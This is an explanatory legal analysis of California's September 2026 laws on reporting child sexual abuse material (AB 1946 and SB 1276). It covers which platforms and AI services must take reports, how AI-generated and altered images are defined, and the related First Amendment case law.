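# Child sexual abuse material reporting requirements in California's September 2026 tech laws

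## What California signed, and three kinds of reporting

AB 1946, a California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, requires social media platforms to give users a conspicuous way to report child sexual abuse material, review those reports, and act on them. The law does not create a state agency to receive reports from platforms, and it does not change the older federal rule under which companies report to a national clearinghouse.

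Police and child-protection groups now use the term child sexual abuse material (CSAM) for images and videos that sexually exploit minors, while federal criminal statutes still use "child pornography". California's reporting law has its own definition, which AB 1946 rewrote. The clearinghouse for reports is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private nonprofit with a formal role under federal law. Its CyberTipline takes reports of child sexual exploitation from companies and the public and passes them to police.

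Newsom signed a second bill the same day, SB 1276, which expands what teachers, doctors and other professionals must report to the authorities to include AI-generated child sexual abuse images.

### The package of 10 September

The two bills belong to a set of 13 on children's online safety. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, called two others the most notable. AB 1709 requires social media companies either to drop "addictive" tools such as infinite scroll for users under 16 or to keep those users off their platforms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged a veto. SB 1119, which OpenAI supported, requires time limits and safety plans for chatbots that minors use. It is called "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine, a California 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT.

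*Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (Wiener, 2026) also lists AB 2, which makes social media companies financially liable if they fail to protect children from harm, and SB 867, which temporarily bans toys with companion chatbots. The best guide to the remaining bills is the governor's office's summary, as reported in Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). It covers subjects including age assurance (checking how old a user is), children's privacy, student data held by schools, school-issued devices, "digital wellness", and child sexual exploitation material made with AI or digitally altered.

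That last item fits SB 1276. The bill became Chapter 192 of the Statutes of 2026 on the day of the ceremony, according to *SB 1276* (2026), a page in the legislative database of the Sacramento newsroom CalMatters. A chapter number is the serial number the Secretary of State gives a bill once it becomes law. AB 1946 became Chapter 185 the same day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1946* (2026). The press accounts don't give either bill's number, but the subjects and date match, so these are almost certainly the bills they describe.

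Based on the published descriptions, these are the only two of the 13 that change who must report CSAM or what they must do about it. Adam's Law requires a chatbot operator to tell parents when the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but that duty is unrelated to CSAM. AB 2 is about paying for injuries to children after they occur.

### Who reports to whom

In its story on the signing, CalMatters accurately reported that AB 1946 "expands companies' responsibilities for acting on child abuse content", but that brief description is easy to misread. The law does not require Meta or TikTok to send reports to the state, and the state has not taken over NCMEC's job. There are three separate reporting systems, each with different reporters and recipients.

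| Who reports | What prompts the report | Who receives it | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user of a social media platform | A reasonable belief that the material is CSAM | The platform | California: AB 1394 (2023), as AB 1946 amends it |
| A company that provides an online service | Knowledge of apparent CSAM on the service | NCMEC, through the CyberTipline | Federal law |
| A professional who works with children, or another mandated reporter | Knowledge or reasonable suspicion, in the course of work, that a child is a victim | Police, or a county welfare or probation department | California: CANRA, as SB 1276 amends it |

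**User to platform.** AB 1946 requires the platform to offer a reporting mechanism and deal with each report within set deadlines. Users who see CSAM have no obligation under the bill to report it. They can report without proof, because the standard is what the user "reasonably believes".

**A company's duty to report to NCMEC** is federal and older than both AB 1394 and AB 1946. It arises when a company learns of apparent CSAM on its service, including through a user's report, so a better reporting button in California may well lead to more CyberTipline reports. The federal duty is legally separate from what California requires the company to do for the user who flagged the image, and meeting one does not satisfy the other.

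**Professional to the authorities.** California's Child Abuse and Neglect Reporting Act (CANRA) requires people in certain jobs, called mandated reporters, to report suspected abuse. AALRR's *SB 848 Amends and Expands Mandated Reporter Definition and Training Requirements*, a law firm's briefing on the rules for schools, lists teachers, instructional aides and classified employees (non-teaching staff) as examples. A mandated reporter who fails to report commits a misdemeanor, so this is the only one of the three systems in which an individual can be prosecuted for not reporting.

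CANRA requires these professionals to report only when they are acting in their professional capacity or within the scope of their employment. A teacher who comes across an image while scrolling at home on a Saturday has no duty to report it under CANRA, but can use the platform's reporting mechanism like any other user.

A single case can trigger all three systems. Suppose a student at a California high school finds an AI-generated image of a classmate on a social media platform, and the image meets each of the relevant legal definitions, which differ. The student reports it through the platform's mechanism, and the platform must review the report and respond. Once the company knows what the image is, it must report to the CyberTipline, and NCMEC passes the report to police. If the student also tells a school counselor, the counselor must report to the police or the county. The police may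 then hear of the same image twice, through independent routes. Nobody in this chain can rely on somebody else having reported, so the counselor must still call even if the platform has taken the image down.

Under AB 1946, the state government receives one kind of document from platforms, an audit of the company's own conduct. A separate part of California law prohibits platforms from knowingly facilitating commercial sexual exploitation. A platform can protect itself against that charge by running a program of audits and giving each board member a copy of every audit. AB 1946 adds the Attorney General to the recipients, along with certain other public officials if they ask. The new law keeps the audits confidential. They are not CSAM reports, and platforms do not use them to pass on individual images or the names of suspects. The Attorney General's other role is to sue companies that break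 the reporting rules.

### From AB 1394 to AB 1946

The user-to-platform system began with AB 1394, a 2023 law in effect since January 2025. It required platforms to give California residents a "reasonably accessible" way to report CSAM and to collect enough information to contact the person who reported it. It also let that person sue a company that did not comply.

AB 1394's reporting procedure and deadlines applied only when the user making the report was the person in the material. A parent, friend or stranger who came across an image could still use the platform's ordinary complaint button, but the law's procedure and deadlines did not cover their reports. Many of the victims for whom such a law matters most could not use the procedure either, because a small child has no account and a teenager may not know that an image exists until somebody else finds it.

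A first attempt to revise the law, AB 1137, failed in 2025. It had the same title as AB 1946 ("Reporting mechanism: child sexual abuse material"), and the legislation tracker LegiPlex lists it as an earlier filing of that bill. AB 1137 stopped in the Appropriations committee, which considers what bills would cost. A bill "held" there stops without a vote of the full house, so the outcome is weak evidence of what most members thought of the idea.

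The Assembly passed AB 1946 by 75 to 0. The Senate then amended it, and the Assembly accepted the amended version by 78 to 0 in a concurrence vote. Broad opposition to the policy in the Assembly was therefore not what stopped the 2025 bill.

AB 1946's changes suggest where legislators thought the 2023 law fell short. The largest change lets users report material in which they do not appear. Others address token compliance. The 2023 law required a "reasonably accessible" reporting mechanism, which a form several menus deep might have satisfied. The mechanism must now also be clear and conspicuous, and the platform must restore it if it breaks. When a reported image matches no known CSAM and the platform has not otherwise blocked it, a person must review it, so an automated system cannot close the report on its own.

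Because AB 1946 lets anyone report an image, it also changed who can sue for damages. AB 1394 gave that right to the "reporting user", who was also the person in the image. If AB 1946 had kept that wording, someone who flagged an image could have collected money for harm done to another person. The new law instead gives the right to the "depicted individual". A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of the bill defined that person as someone shown as a minor in CSAM on a platform, "including through the use of digitization or artificial intelligence". Under that definition, a person can have a claim even if they were never photographed or filmed.

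Under existing law, a platform is treated as having knowledge for the prohibition on facilitating commercial sexual exploitation if users have reported material through the mechanism for four consecutive months. AB 1946 also removes the four-month condition, which had given slow platforms more time before users' reports counted as knowledge.

The successive digests in CalMatters show that legislators narrowed the bill in two places. Earlier versions covered an image of an identifiable individual "who is, or reasonably appears to be," a minor, while the final text requires that the individual be a minor. Earlier versions also required platforms to put every report through hash matching, which compares a short code computed from a file with the codes of known CSAM. The final digest drops that blanket requirement and keeps human review for reports without a match. Legislators also made the audits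 confidential; an earlier version would have sent them to the Attorney General without exempting them from California's public records law.

The first of these cuts probably matters most for AI-generated images. A wholly invented face may look like a child's, but it belongs to no real person whose age could be established. The deleted wording, "reasonably appears to be", might have supported an argument that such images were covered, although the word "identifiable" was already an obstacle.

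Los Angeles City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto proposed SB 1276, and Senator Susan Rubio introduced it on 20 February 2026. The Senate approved it 33 to 0 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1276*, 2026). Feldstein Soto argued that the bill was needed because criminal law and CANRA defined the exploitation of children differently, which could leave mandated reporters unsure whether they had to report a given image.

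### When the rules take effect

AB 1946 takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text names no date, so it follows the default in the California constitution, under which a law from a regular session takes effect on the first 1 January after a 90-day waiting period. That period runs from 10 September to 9 December 2026. Urgency measures take effect immediately but need a two-thirds vote. AB 1946 twice received at least two-thirds of the vote in the Assembly, but it was not written as an urgency measure.

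The same date applies to SB 1276, which the Senate Committee on Public Safety's *SB 1276* (2026) lists as a non-urgency bill. This is the second change for schools in two years. SB 848 expanded the definition of a mandated reporter from 1 January 2026, and a year later SB 1276 expands what mandated reporters must report.

AB 1394 applies in its original form until the end of 2026, so a user who reports an image of somebody else has no right to the statutory procedure until January 2027. California's Civil Code is not retroactive unless it expressly provides otherwise, so a platform's handling of a December report should fall under the old rules. If the image is still online in the new year, a user can report it again.

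## Which platforms and AI services must take reports

California's reporting rules apply to any "social media platform". The term covers many services much smaller than Facebook or TikTok, but it leaves out most AI chatbots and image generators. AB 1946 uses the definition in section 22675 of the Business and Professions Code, which is part of a separate law on social media companies' terms of service. AB 1946 also excludes encrypted messaging and services run by certain nonprofits.

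AB 1946 did not change which services are covered. *AB 1946 (Wicks)* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, lists the same test and the same kinds of exclusion under existing law. A service that did not have to take reports under AB 1394 still will not have to in January 2027, unless the service itself changes.

### The test in section 22675

According to Legalfina's *Section § 22675*, a platform must be a "public or semipublic" internet service or app with users in California, though the company behind it can be based anywhere. The "public or semipublic" requirement excludes tools that a business uses for internal communication, as long as only its employees and affiliates have access. An office chat workspace restricted in this way is therefore not a platform, even if employees have profiles and post photos.

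A "substantial function" of the service must be to connect users so that they can interact socially with each other inside it. This does not have to be the main function, so a fitness app or an online game could qualify if people also use it to socialize. Email and direct messaging alone do not count, so a plain texting app fails this part of the test whether or not it encrypts messages.

The service must also allow users to do all of the following:

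- build a public or semipublic profile for signing in and using the service;
- build a list of other users with whom they share a social connection;
- create or post content that other users can see, for instance on a message board, in a chat room or in a main feed.

A news site where readers comment under their own profiles has two of these features. If readers can't also keep a list of contacts, the site is not a social media platform, and California's CSAM reporting rules do not apply to it. The rules also do not apply to a message board without accounts, even though the law's purpose is to get abuse images taken down.

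The contact list is probably the feature most open to argument, but a list of followed accounts very likely qualifies. The statute refers to people with whom a user "shares" a connection, which could mean that both sides have to agree to it, as with Facebook friends. That reading might exclude services where people follow one another's accounts without needing agreement. But TikTok and X work that way, and it is hard to believe that legislators meant to leave them out of a law about social media.

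File storage is mostly outside the rules too. Section 22675's definition of "content" excludes media that people upload only for storage, transfer or collaboration. Files kept on a cloud drive for those purposes therefore don't count as content, even if users share folders.

### No exemption for small companies

No size or revenue threshold applies to the CSAM rules. Section 22680 exempts companies with less than $100 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, but only from "this chapter", meaning the terms-of-service law. The CSAM rules are in the Civil Code and use only that chapter's definition in section 22675, which contains no revenue figure.

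Another part of the Civil Code supports this reading. The definition in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3273.90* also borrows from section 22675, but adds that the platform must generate more than $100 million a year, which would be unnecessary if the borrowed definition already included that threshold. Legislators have also explicitly spared small companies in other laws. California's cyberbullying law has its own exemption for them (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22589.4*, 2025), and one of the bills that Newsom signed alongside AB 1946 makes platforms liable for injuries to children only if they bring in more than $100 million a year, Xinhua reported.

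A hobby forum run by one person, with profiles, friend lists and some users in California, has the same reporting duties as Instagram. Those duties could be a heavy burden, since they include deadlines and, for some reports, human review.

Section 22681 exempts services from the terms-of-service law if their users interact only through direct messages, commercial transactions or consumer reviews, but that exemption doesn't carry over to CSAM reports either. A marketplace or review site would have to argue that it doesn't meet the section 22675 test. Many marketplaces would win that argument, because buyers and sellers are not there to socialize. A restaurant review site where people follow reviewers and chat with them is a closer case.

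The cyberbullying law also exempts platforms whose primary function is letting people play video games. AB 1946 has no such exemption, so a game with player profiles, friend lists and public chat could well be covered.

### Encrypted messages, direct messages and nonprofits

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company carrying the message therefore can't compare an attached image with known CSAM, or ask an employee to look at the image, unless somebody in the conversation supplies a readable copy.

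AB 1946 excludes stand-alone messaging services that use end-to-end encryption, as well as the encrypted portion of any larger platform. If a social network encrypts private messages but not its public feed, it must take reports only about the feed.

Ordinary direct messages are different because the company can open them. Under the enacted text, as carried by the legislation tracker GovBuddy, the reporting mechanism must accept material sent or received through messaging systems without end-to-end encryption. Platforms therefore can't rely on section 22675 to exclude these messages. Under that section, direct messaging alone does not make a service a platform, but this rule only helps decide whether a service is covered. Once a service qualifies because of its other features, users can report what they receive in its unencrypted messages.

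Earlier versions of the bill referred to direct messages without mentioning encryption, according to the Senate committee and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1946 (Wicks)* (2026). The final wording probably clarified the bill more than it narrowed it, since existing law already excluded encrypted services.

The exclusion is wider than the technology requires. The recipient of an encrypted image sees it unscrambled, and an app can let them send the company a readable copy with a complaint. Legislators could have required platforms to accept such reports without changing the encryption. Platforms may offer a reporting button in encrypted chats, but AB 1946 does not require one.

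The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline fell by 19% in 2024. It attributed almost all of the drop to Meta, which submits roughly two-thirds of the reports and had adopted end-to-end encryption on Facebook and Messenger. The 19% figure accounts for Meta's new practice of bundling related reports.

These are reports from companies to NCMEC, so they don't measure how many users would have complained to a platform. They suggest that encrypted conversations, where California gives users no right to a response from the platform, hide a good deal of material that companies used to find for themselves. A company can reduce its duties under AB 1946 by encrypting more of its service. Someone who receives CSAM in an encrypted chat can still report it directly to the CyberTipline.

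The nonprofit exclusion covers services owned or operated by organizations that are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code, which applies to charities and similar organizations. It covers Wikipedia, for example, because the Wikimedia Foundation has that status. It does not cover services of nonprofits exempt under other provisions, such as most trade associations. The rule does not depend on how large the service is or how much of it is social networking.

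### Chatbots and image generators

Section 22675 defines "artificial intelligence" but doesn't use the term in its definition of a platform, so an AI service is covered if it meets the same test as any other service. The answers below are interpretations of the statute's text, not rulings by a court or the Attorney General.

| Service | Must it take CSAM reports under AB 1946? | What decides it |
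|---|---|---|
| A plain chatbot | No | Users interact with software and not with each other |
| A stand-alone image generator | No | It does not connect users socially and has no list of connections |
| An AI app with a public feed and profiles | Probably, if users can also follow or befriend one another | The list of connections, and whether socializing is a substantial function |
| A chatbot built into a social network | The network must, and this very likely includes material the chatbot produces there | The material is on a service that already qualifies as a platform |

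**A plain chatbot** does not meet the social interaction element. The statute is about connecting users with each other, and software is not a user in any ordinary sense, even if a person feels close to it. Many chatbots let people share conversations by link, but that doesn't change much without profiles and contact lists. Group chats would make the question harder, though a company could argue that they are just another form of direct messaging.

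The result is the same for a stand-alone image generator, for similar reasons. A public gallery of users' creations might satisfy the posting element, and a page for each creator the profile element. But the service would still need a way for users to connect, and social interaction would have to be a substantial part of what it offers.

**AI apps with a feed** can meet the requirements of section 22675. An app that lets people generate videos, publish them under their own profiles, follow other creators and comment on their work has everything the section requires, even if AI made all the videos. Without the follow button, the same app probably wouldn't qualify, even with the same feed and videos, because the statute requires that users be able to do everything on its list.

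A social network with a built-in chatbot, such as Instagram with Meta AI, is already a platform. Its users can report material that is "displayed, stored, or hosted" there, and AB 1946 does not require that a human posted it. Users can therefore report an image that the chatbot adds to a public thread as they would any other image.

It is less clear whether the law covers a private conversation with the chatbot. Its plain wording does if the company stores the conversation as part of the social network and does not use end-to-end encryption. The company might argue that the chatbot is a separate product that appears inside the network. That argument would be stronger for a chatbot with its own website or app, which would have to pass the test separately and would usually fail. The same image from the same AI model could then be reportable on the social network but not on the chatbot's own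 website or app.

The duty to take reports depends on where the image is, not which tool made it. When someone posts an image made with a stand-alone generator on a covered platform, any California user of that platform can report it there if it meets the legal definition of CSAM. The platform can then block that copy. But AB 1946 gives nobody a way to make the generator's owner accept a report, even though that company is best placed to stop the tool from producing more. Whether AI companies are "providers" that must report to NCMEC is a separate question of federal law.

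### What the chatbot laws require

California has passed two laws on companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that hold human-like conversations and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. Both laws concern what a chatbot shows or says to children, and neither requires operators to report CSAM to NCMEC, the police or the state.

The older law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), excludes bots used only for customer service, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. This duty does not involve passing on reports.

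SB 243 does require operators to send an annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027. That report covers crisis referrals and the operator's protocols on suicidal ideation. It may include only the information listed in the law, so operators could not use it to report CSAM. *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) gives July 2027 as the effective date for all of SB 243, but in the statute that date applies only to the annual report.

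SB 1119, or Adam's Law, goes further on prevention by requiring operators that allow child users to take reasonable measures against sexual content involving a child user (enacted text in GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The measures must also address depictions of the child or anyone else in such material, including sexual deepfakes. An operator that does not determine users' ages must extend the protections to everyone.

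SB 1119 adopts AB 1946's definition of "child sexual abuse material" by cross-reference, but its prevention rules use the undefined phrase "sexual abuse material". A court would probably treat the two as the same, because the law doesn't otherwise use the defined term.

SB 1119 provides for a public channel through which third parties can tell an operator about an incident involving a "child safety risk", which is the closest the law comes to a reporting system. A parent could use the channel to report that a chatbot had sent sexual images to their daughter, if this risked severe psychological harm. The law sets no deadline for the operator to read or answer a report, and it does not require the operator to remove anything.

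The channel is also limited because the law defines the relevant harms as those caused by "the child's use" of a companion chatbot. If an adult stranger uses a chatbot to make a sexual image of a teenager, the harm to her seems to fall outside this definition, because her own use of the chatbot did not cause it. The operator might still act on her complaint, but the text does not appear to require it to offer her a channel.

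By January 2028, the Attorney General must also set up a way for consumers to complain to the state about companion chatbots. Operators have no duty to use this system to report what their users do.

SB 1119 also appears to leave a six-month gap in California's protections. It deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, including the one on sexually explicit content. The deletion has no delayed date, so under the usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the replacement duties on sexual content don't become operative until 1 July 2027. Between those dates, neither chatbot law will specifically require operators to prevent sexual content for minors, though other state and federal laws will still apply. Legislators may correct the dates before the gap begins.

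A companion app can come under both SB 1119 and AB 1946 if it has profiles, contact lists and a public feed where users socialize. SB 1119's duties add to those in other laws, so such an app would still have to take CSAM reports even if it complied with SB 1119.

AB 1705, which covers pornographic websites, became law on 30 September 2026. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1705* (2026), the law does not require these sites to report CSAM, but they must use ordinary care to keep out sexual content showing minors or people who did not consent, and get a signed certification from each uploader.

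## What images count, including AI-generated ones

A platform must block a reported image only if there is a reasonable basis to believe that it is CSAM. From January 2027, an image counts as CSAM under section 3273.65 of the Civil Code if it fits either of two categories. The first is child pornography as federal criminal law defines it, together with some obscene depictions. The second is an intimate image of an identifiable person who is a minor.

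AI-generated images can qualify under either part. A realistic fake of a real child will often meet both. An image of a child who does not exist can meet only the federal part, and that is where most of the constitutional doubt lies. (SB 1276 has its own definition for mandated reporters.)

### Child pornography and obscene depictions

The federal definition is in 18 U.S.C. 2256(8). California adopts it "as amended from time to time", so any change that Congress makes carries over without a vote in Sacramento. It covers only depictions of "sexually explicit conduct", which in federal law means sexual acts, real or simulated, and also the lascivious display of genitals. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarizes it, such an image is child pornography if it fits one of three descriptions:

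- **Actual minor:** a real minor took part in the conduct when the image was made.
- **Lookalike:** it is a digital or computer-generated image of a minor engaging in the conduct, or is indistinguishable from one.
- **Altered image:** somebody created or changed it so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in the conduct.

AB 1946 adds obscene images covered by 18 U.S.C. 1466A, a 2003 federal criminal statute. Section 1466A applies to obscene visual depictions of any kind, including drawings and cartoons, even if the minor does not exist. Under the Supreme Court's test, a work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex, and if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

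AB 1394 treated obscenity differently, covering not only child pornography but also "obscene matter" that showed a minor "personally engaging in, or personally simulating" sexual conduct. California's test for obscene matter is nearly the same as the federal one but uses statewide standards. The word "personally" suggests a real child, and because only the person in the image could use the reporting procedure, nobody could have used it to report an image of an invented child. AB 1946 replaced this category with intimate images. "Obscene matter" still has its own entry in section 3273.65, but the definition of CSAM no longer uses the term, so the entry looks like a leftover.

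### Intimate images of identifiable minors

The enacted text, as carried by CalMatters, defines an "intimate visual depiction" as one that shows any of the following:

- an identifiable individual's uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or postpubescent female nipple;
- bodily sexual fluids on, or coming from, an identifiable individual's body;
- an identifiable individual engaging in sexually explicit conduct.

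Nudity is therefore enough for an image to count. AB 1394's definition probably excluded a nude image of a 15-year-old who was not in a sexual pose, no matter how much the image harmed her.

An **identifiable individual** is someone who appears in the image at least in part, and whose face, likeness or other distinguishing characteristic, such as a unique birthmark, is displayed in connection with it. The definition comes from the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the 2025 federal law on nonconsensual intimate images. It doesn't require the platform's reviewer to be able to name the person, which matters when whoever reports the image doesn't know the person either.

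A **digital forgery** is an intimate visual depiction of an identifiable individual made with software, AI or other technical means, including by altering a genuine picture. It must be indistinguishable from an authentic depiction of that individual to a reasonable person viewing it as a whole. Intimate visual depictions include images made "through a digital forgery or otherwise", so an image can count even if the body in it is not the child's.

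In applying the phrase "who is a minor", a court would very likely look at the person's age in the image. Read literally, the phrase would stop covering a nude image of a 16-year-old on her 18th birthday. Legislators can't have meant that, since they amended the bill so that adults can sue on their own behalf over images of themselves as minors.

More seriously, the definition does not require a sexual purpose. On its face, it covers a family photograph of an unclothed toddler, or a medical image that includes the patient's face. The TAKE IT DOWN Act uses much the same definitions, but its crime of publishing an intimate image of a minor also requires an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse somebody. California borrowed the definitions without the intent requirement. Few people will report a relative's holiday pictures as CSAM, but if someone does, the platform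 has little basis in the text for leaving them up.

### A faulty cross-reference

The intimate-image part also refers to 15 U.S.C. 6851, the federal statute that lets people sue over the disclosure of their intimate images. Congress made a drafting error in that statute's definition by placing sexually explicit conduct inside the item on bodily fluids, where it makes little sense, when it should be a separate item.

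Congress had not fixed the mistake when the California Senate Judiciary Committee reported on it for a hearing on 30 June 2026, but a bill to correct it, H.R. 8516, was pending. If that bill or a similar one passes, the correction will automatically apply to California's law.

The error should have little effect in California, because section 3273.65 has its own definition of an intimate visual depiction, which lists sexually explicit conduct separately. An image of an identifiable minor engaging in such conduct will nearly always be child pornography as well.

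Another problem with the cross-reference is that a platform could use it to argue that California's intimate-image part covers only genuine photographs. H.R. 8516 would also extend the federal right to sue to digitally created images, which implies that the existing statute may not cover them. The platform could claim that California imported the same limit. This argument should fail because it would leave California's definition of "digital forgery" without effect, but legislators could have avoided it by omitting the reference.

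### Five images

| Image | Child pornography, or obscene under section 1466A? | Intimate image of an identifiable minor? |
|---|---|---|
| A photograph of a real child | Yes, if it shows sexually explicit conduct | Yes, if the child is identifiable; nudity is enough |
| A real child's face on a generated body | Yes, if it shows sexually explicit conduct | Yes, if it looks authentic; nudity is enough |
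| A photorealistic image of no real child | Yes on the wording, if it shows sexually explicit conduct, but on firm constitutional ground only if obscene | No, because nobody is identifiable |
| A drawing of an invented child | Only if obscene | No |
| A photograph of an adult who looks young | Probably not | No |

**A photograph of a real child** falls outside both parts of the definition only if it shows nudity without sexually explicit conduct and nothing in it makes the child recognizable. It doesn't matter who took the picture, so an image a teenager took of herself counts.

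AB 1946 changes the law most for images that put **a real child's face on a generated body**. A Senate committee analysis carried by CalMatters describes students who used AI to turn clothed photographs of classmates into nude ones. Because many of these fakes show only nudity, a victim might have had to argue under AB 1394 that the pose was lascivious. From January, she only has to be identifiable in a convincing fake.

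It is less clear whether crude fakes count. An obvious paste-up that shows sexually explicit conduct may be an altered image under federal law, which doesn't expressly require that it look authentic. If it shows only nudity, it is not a digital forgery, and the person reporting it would have to rely on the words "or otherwise", which a platform could argue refer to genuine photographs. An uploader might also argue that a visible "AI-generated" label makes a realistic fake distinguishable from an authentic picture. I don't expect a court to accept that, since anyone could then avoid the law by adding a caption.

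**A photorealistic image of no real child** fits the lookalike description if it shows sexually explicit conduct. Nudity alone is not enough, because the only part of the definition that covers it requires an identifiable person. This helps platforms because reviewers often can't tell whether the child in a realistic image exists, and the definition doesn't require them to determine this when the image shows sexually explicit conduct.

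**A drawing** of an invented child is not a lookalike if anyone can see that it is a drawing, so it can count as CSAM only under section 1466A. In the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images argued that the statute was unconstitutional as applied to him because the images showed no real children. The court disagreed, reasoning that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images whether the children are real or fictional. In March, his lawyers asked the Supreme Court to take the case, describing the material as a hand-drawn cartoon that involved no real or real-looking person (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). A drawing that is merely tasteless, or that has serious artistic value, is not CSAM under section 1466A.

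**An adult who looks young** is not a minor, so the intimate-image part does not apply. The lookalike wording could in theory be stretched to cover a digital photograph of an adult who passes for 16, but that reading would conflict with the Supreme Court's 2002 decision on virtual images, discussed below. The platform may block the picture anyway, because it needs only a reasonable basis to believe the picture is CSAM. Without proof of age, a young face may be its main evidence.

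AI has made images that show a recognizable adult as a child more common. The intimate-image part does not cover them, because the person depicted is not a minor. The federal part can cover an image of this kind if it is an indistinguishable lookalike or is obscene. Prosecutors already use obscenity law for such images. The Justice Department (2026) reported that a federal jury convicted a man whose AI-made obscene images depicted female celebrities as minors. He was also convicted of receiving child pornography that showed real children.

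### Why "reasonably appears to be" disappeared

The phrase "reasonably appears to be", which the Senate struck from AB 1946 on 21 August, would have covered these altered images of adults more directly. It was still in the bill's 18 May version, according to the California Assembly's *AB 1946 (Wicks and Krell)* (2026).

Neither of the Senate's August floor analyses gives a reason for the change. The one dated 15 August predates it, and the one dated 24 August mentions only that the amendments "modify and refine various definitions". The most likely reason, inferred from the earlier debate, is constitutional caution.

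The California Senate Judiciary Committee had pointed out in June that the phrase could be read in two ways. If it meant AI images that make an identified person look younger, the committee doubted that the First Amendment would protect them. If it also meant sexual images of adults who look young, the state would be restricting material with some constitutional protection. The committee thought California had a strong case even under the broader reading, but it left the question to the courts.

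In April, TechNet (2026), a technology trade group writing for a coalition, had also raised concerns about the "reasonably appears" wording and digital forgeries. Legislators dropped the wording but kept digital forgeries in the bill. The same August amendments removed the blanket hash-matching requirement and adjusted the deadlines, which were also on TechNet's list. Legislators seem to have responded selectively to the industry's objections, giving up the language that was hardest to defend.

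Lawmakers may also have found a partial substitute in section 1466A, an obscenity statute that the final text includes but the June committee analysis doesn't mention. It covers images of people who only appear to be children, and it is less open to constitutional challenge. California's criminal law already combines obscenity and apparent age in one felony, which the California Senate Public Safety Committee says covers obscene matter with an AI-generated depiction of "what appears to be" a person under 18 engaging in sexual conduct.

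### What the First Amendment allows

Under the Constitution, the government may ban a sexual image because making or circulating it harms a real child, or because the image is obscene. The first reason does not normally apply to an AI-generated image of an invented child, so a ban on such an image normally has to be based on obscenity.

The Supreme Court established the first reason in *New York v. Ferber* (1982). The appeals court opinion in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reviews that case and later ones. Ferber had sold an undercover police officer two films of boys engaged in sexual conduct. New York's highest court overturned his conviction, partly because the state's law was not limited to obscene works and could reach medical and educational material. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the First Amendment does not protect child sexual abuse material even when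 it is not obscene, because producing it involves abusing a child, circulating it adds to the harm, and selling it gives people a reason to make more.

That reasoning supports most of AB 1946's definition. It plainly applies to photographs of real children engaged in sexually explicit conduct. It gives less support for including images of simple nudity, because New York's law was about sexual conduct, including lewd exhibition of the genitals. A platform that challenged the definition over an innocent family photograph would focus on this weakness.

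In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court considered images made without any real child. Congress had extended the definition of child pornography in 1996 to any image that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. A trade association for the adult-entertainment industry sued. The Court struck down that provision because *Ferber* rested on harm to the children used in production, and here there were none. The government offered four other justifications, and the Court rejected each:

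- **Abusers could use virtual images to seduce children.** The Court answered that the government can't ban speech fit for adults because it may fall into children's hands.
- **The images could encourage pedophiles to commit abuse.** The Court found only a remote connection between the images and any resulting abuse.
- **A ban would help eliminate the market for real images.** The Court found this implausible: if virtual images were a true substitute, few people would risk prosecution by abusing real children.
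- **Virtual images make it harder to prosecute people over real ones.** The Court held that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech.

The last answer has held up least well, because fakes were easier to spot when it was given. Justice Thomas warned in a separate opinion that technology might one day make it impossible to prove that an image showed a real child. If that happened, he wrote, the government might have a compelling interest in regulating some lawful images too.

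The decision did not address the ban on altered images of real children, which nobody had challenged. The Court remarked that such images "implicate the interests of real children" and are in that sense closer to *Ferber*. AB 1946's treatment of digital forgeries therefore looks fairly safe, at least for sexual images. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that no court has squarely decided whether the First Amendment protects AI-generated sexual images of an identifiable child, but found it hard to imagine a court ruling that it does.

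Congress responded to the 2002 decision with two changes that now matter in California. It replaced "appears to be" with the narrower "indistinguishable from", which is the source of today's lookalike description. It also passed section 1466A, which covers obscene images even if no real child is involved. Section 1466A is less open to constitutional challenge, because the lookalike description still covers images that involve no real child and are not obscene, and the Court's reasoning in 2002 did not depend on how realistic the images were.

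### Anderegg and private possession

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government can't punish a person for merely possessing obscene material at home. The Court refused to extend that protection to images of real children in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), because the state was trying to protect the victims, not control the owner's thoughts. Neither case settled whether the government can punish a person for possessing obscene material at home when the child depicted is not real.

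That question reached the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit in the prosecution of Steven Anderegg. The case began in October 2023, when Meta reported to the CyberTipline that an Instagram user had sent apparently AI-generated images to a minor's account. Prosecutors charged Anderegg under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring them to a minor under 16. They conceded that the images showed no actual child.

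The trial court dismissed the possession charge, and the appeals court affirmed on 25 August 2026. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Judge Lee (2026) wrote that today's image generators were probably unimaginable in 2002. The court had concerns about where the precedents drew the line, Lee wrote, but was "not free to redraw" it.

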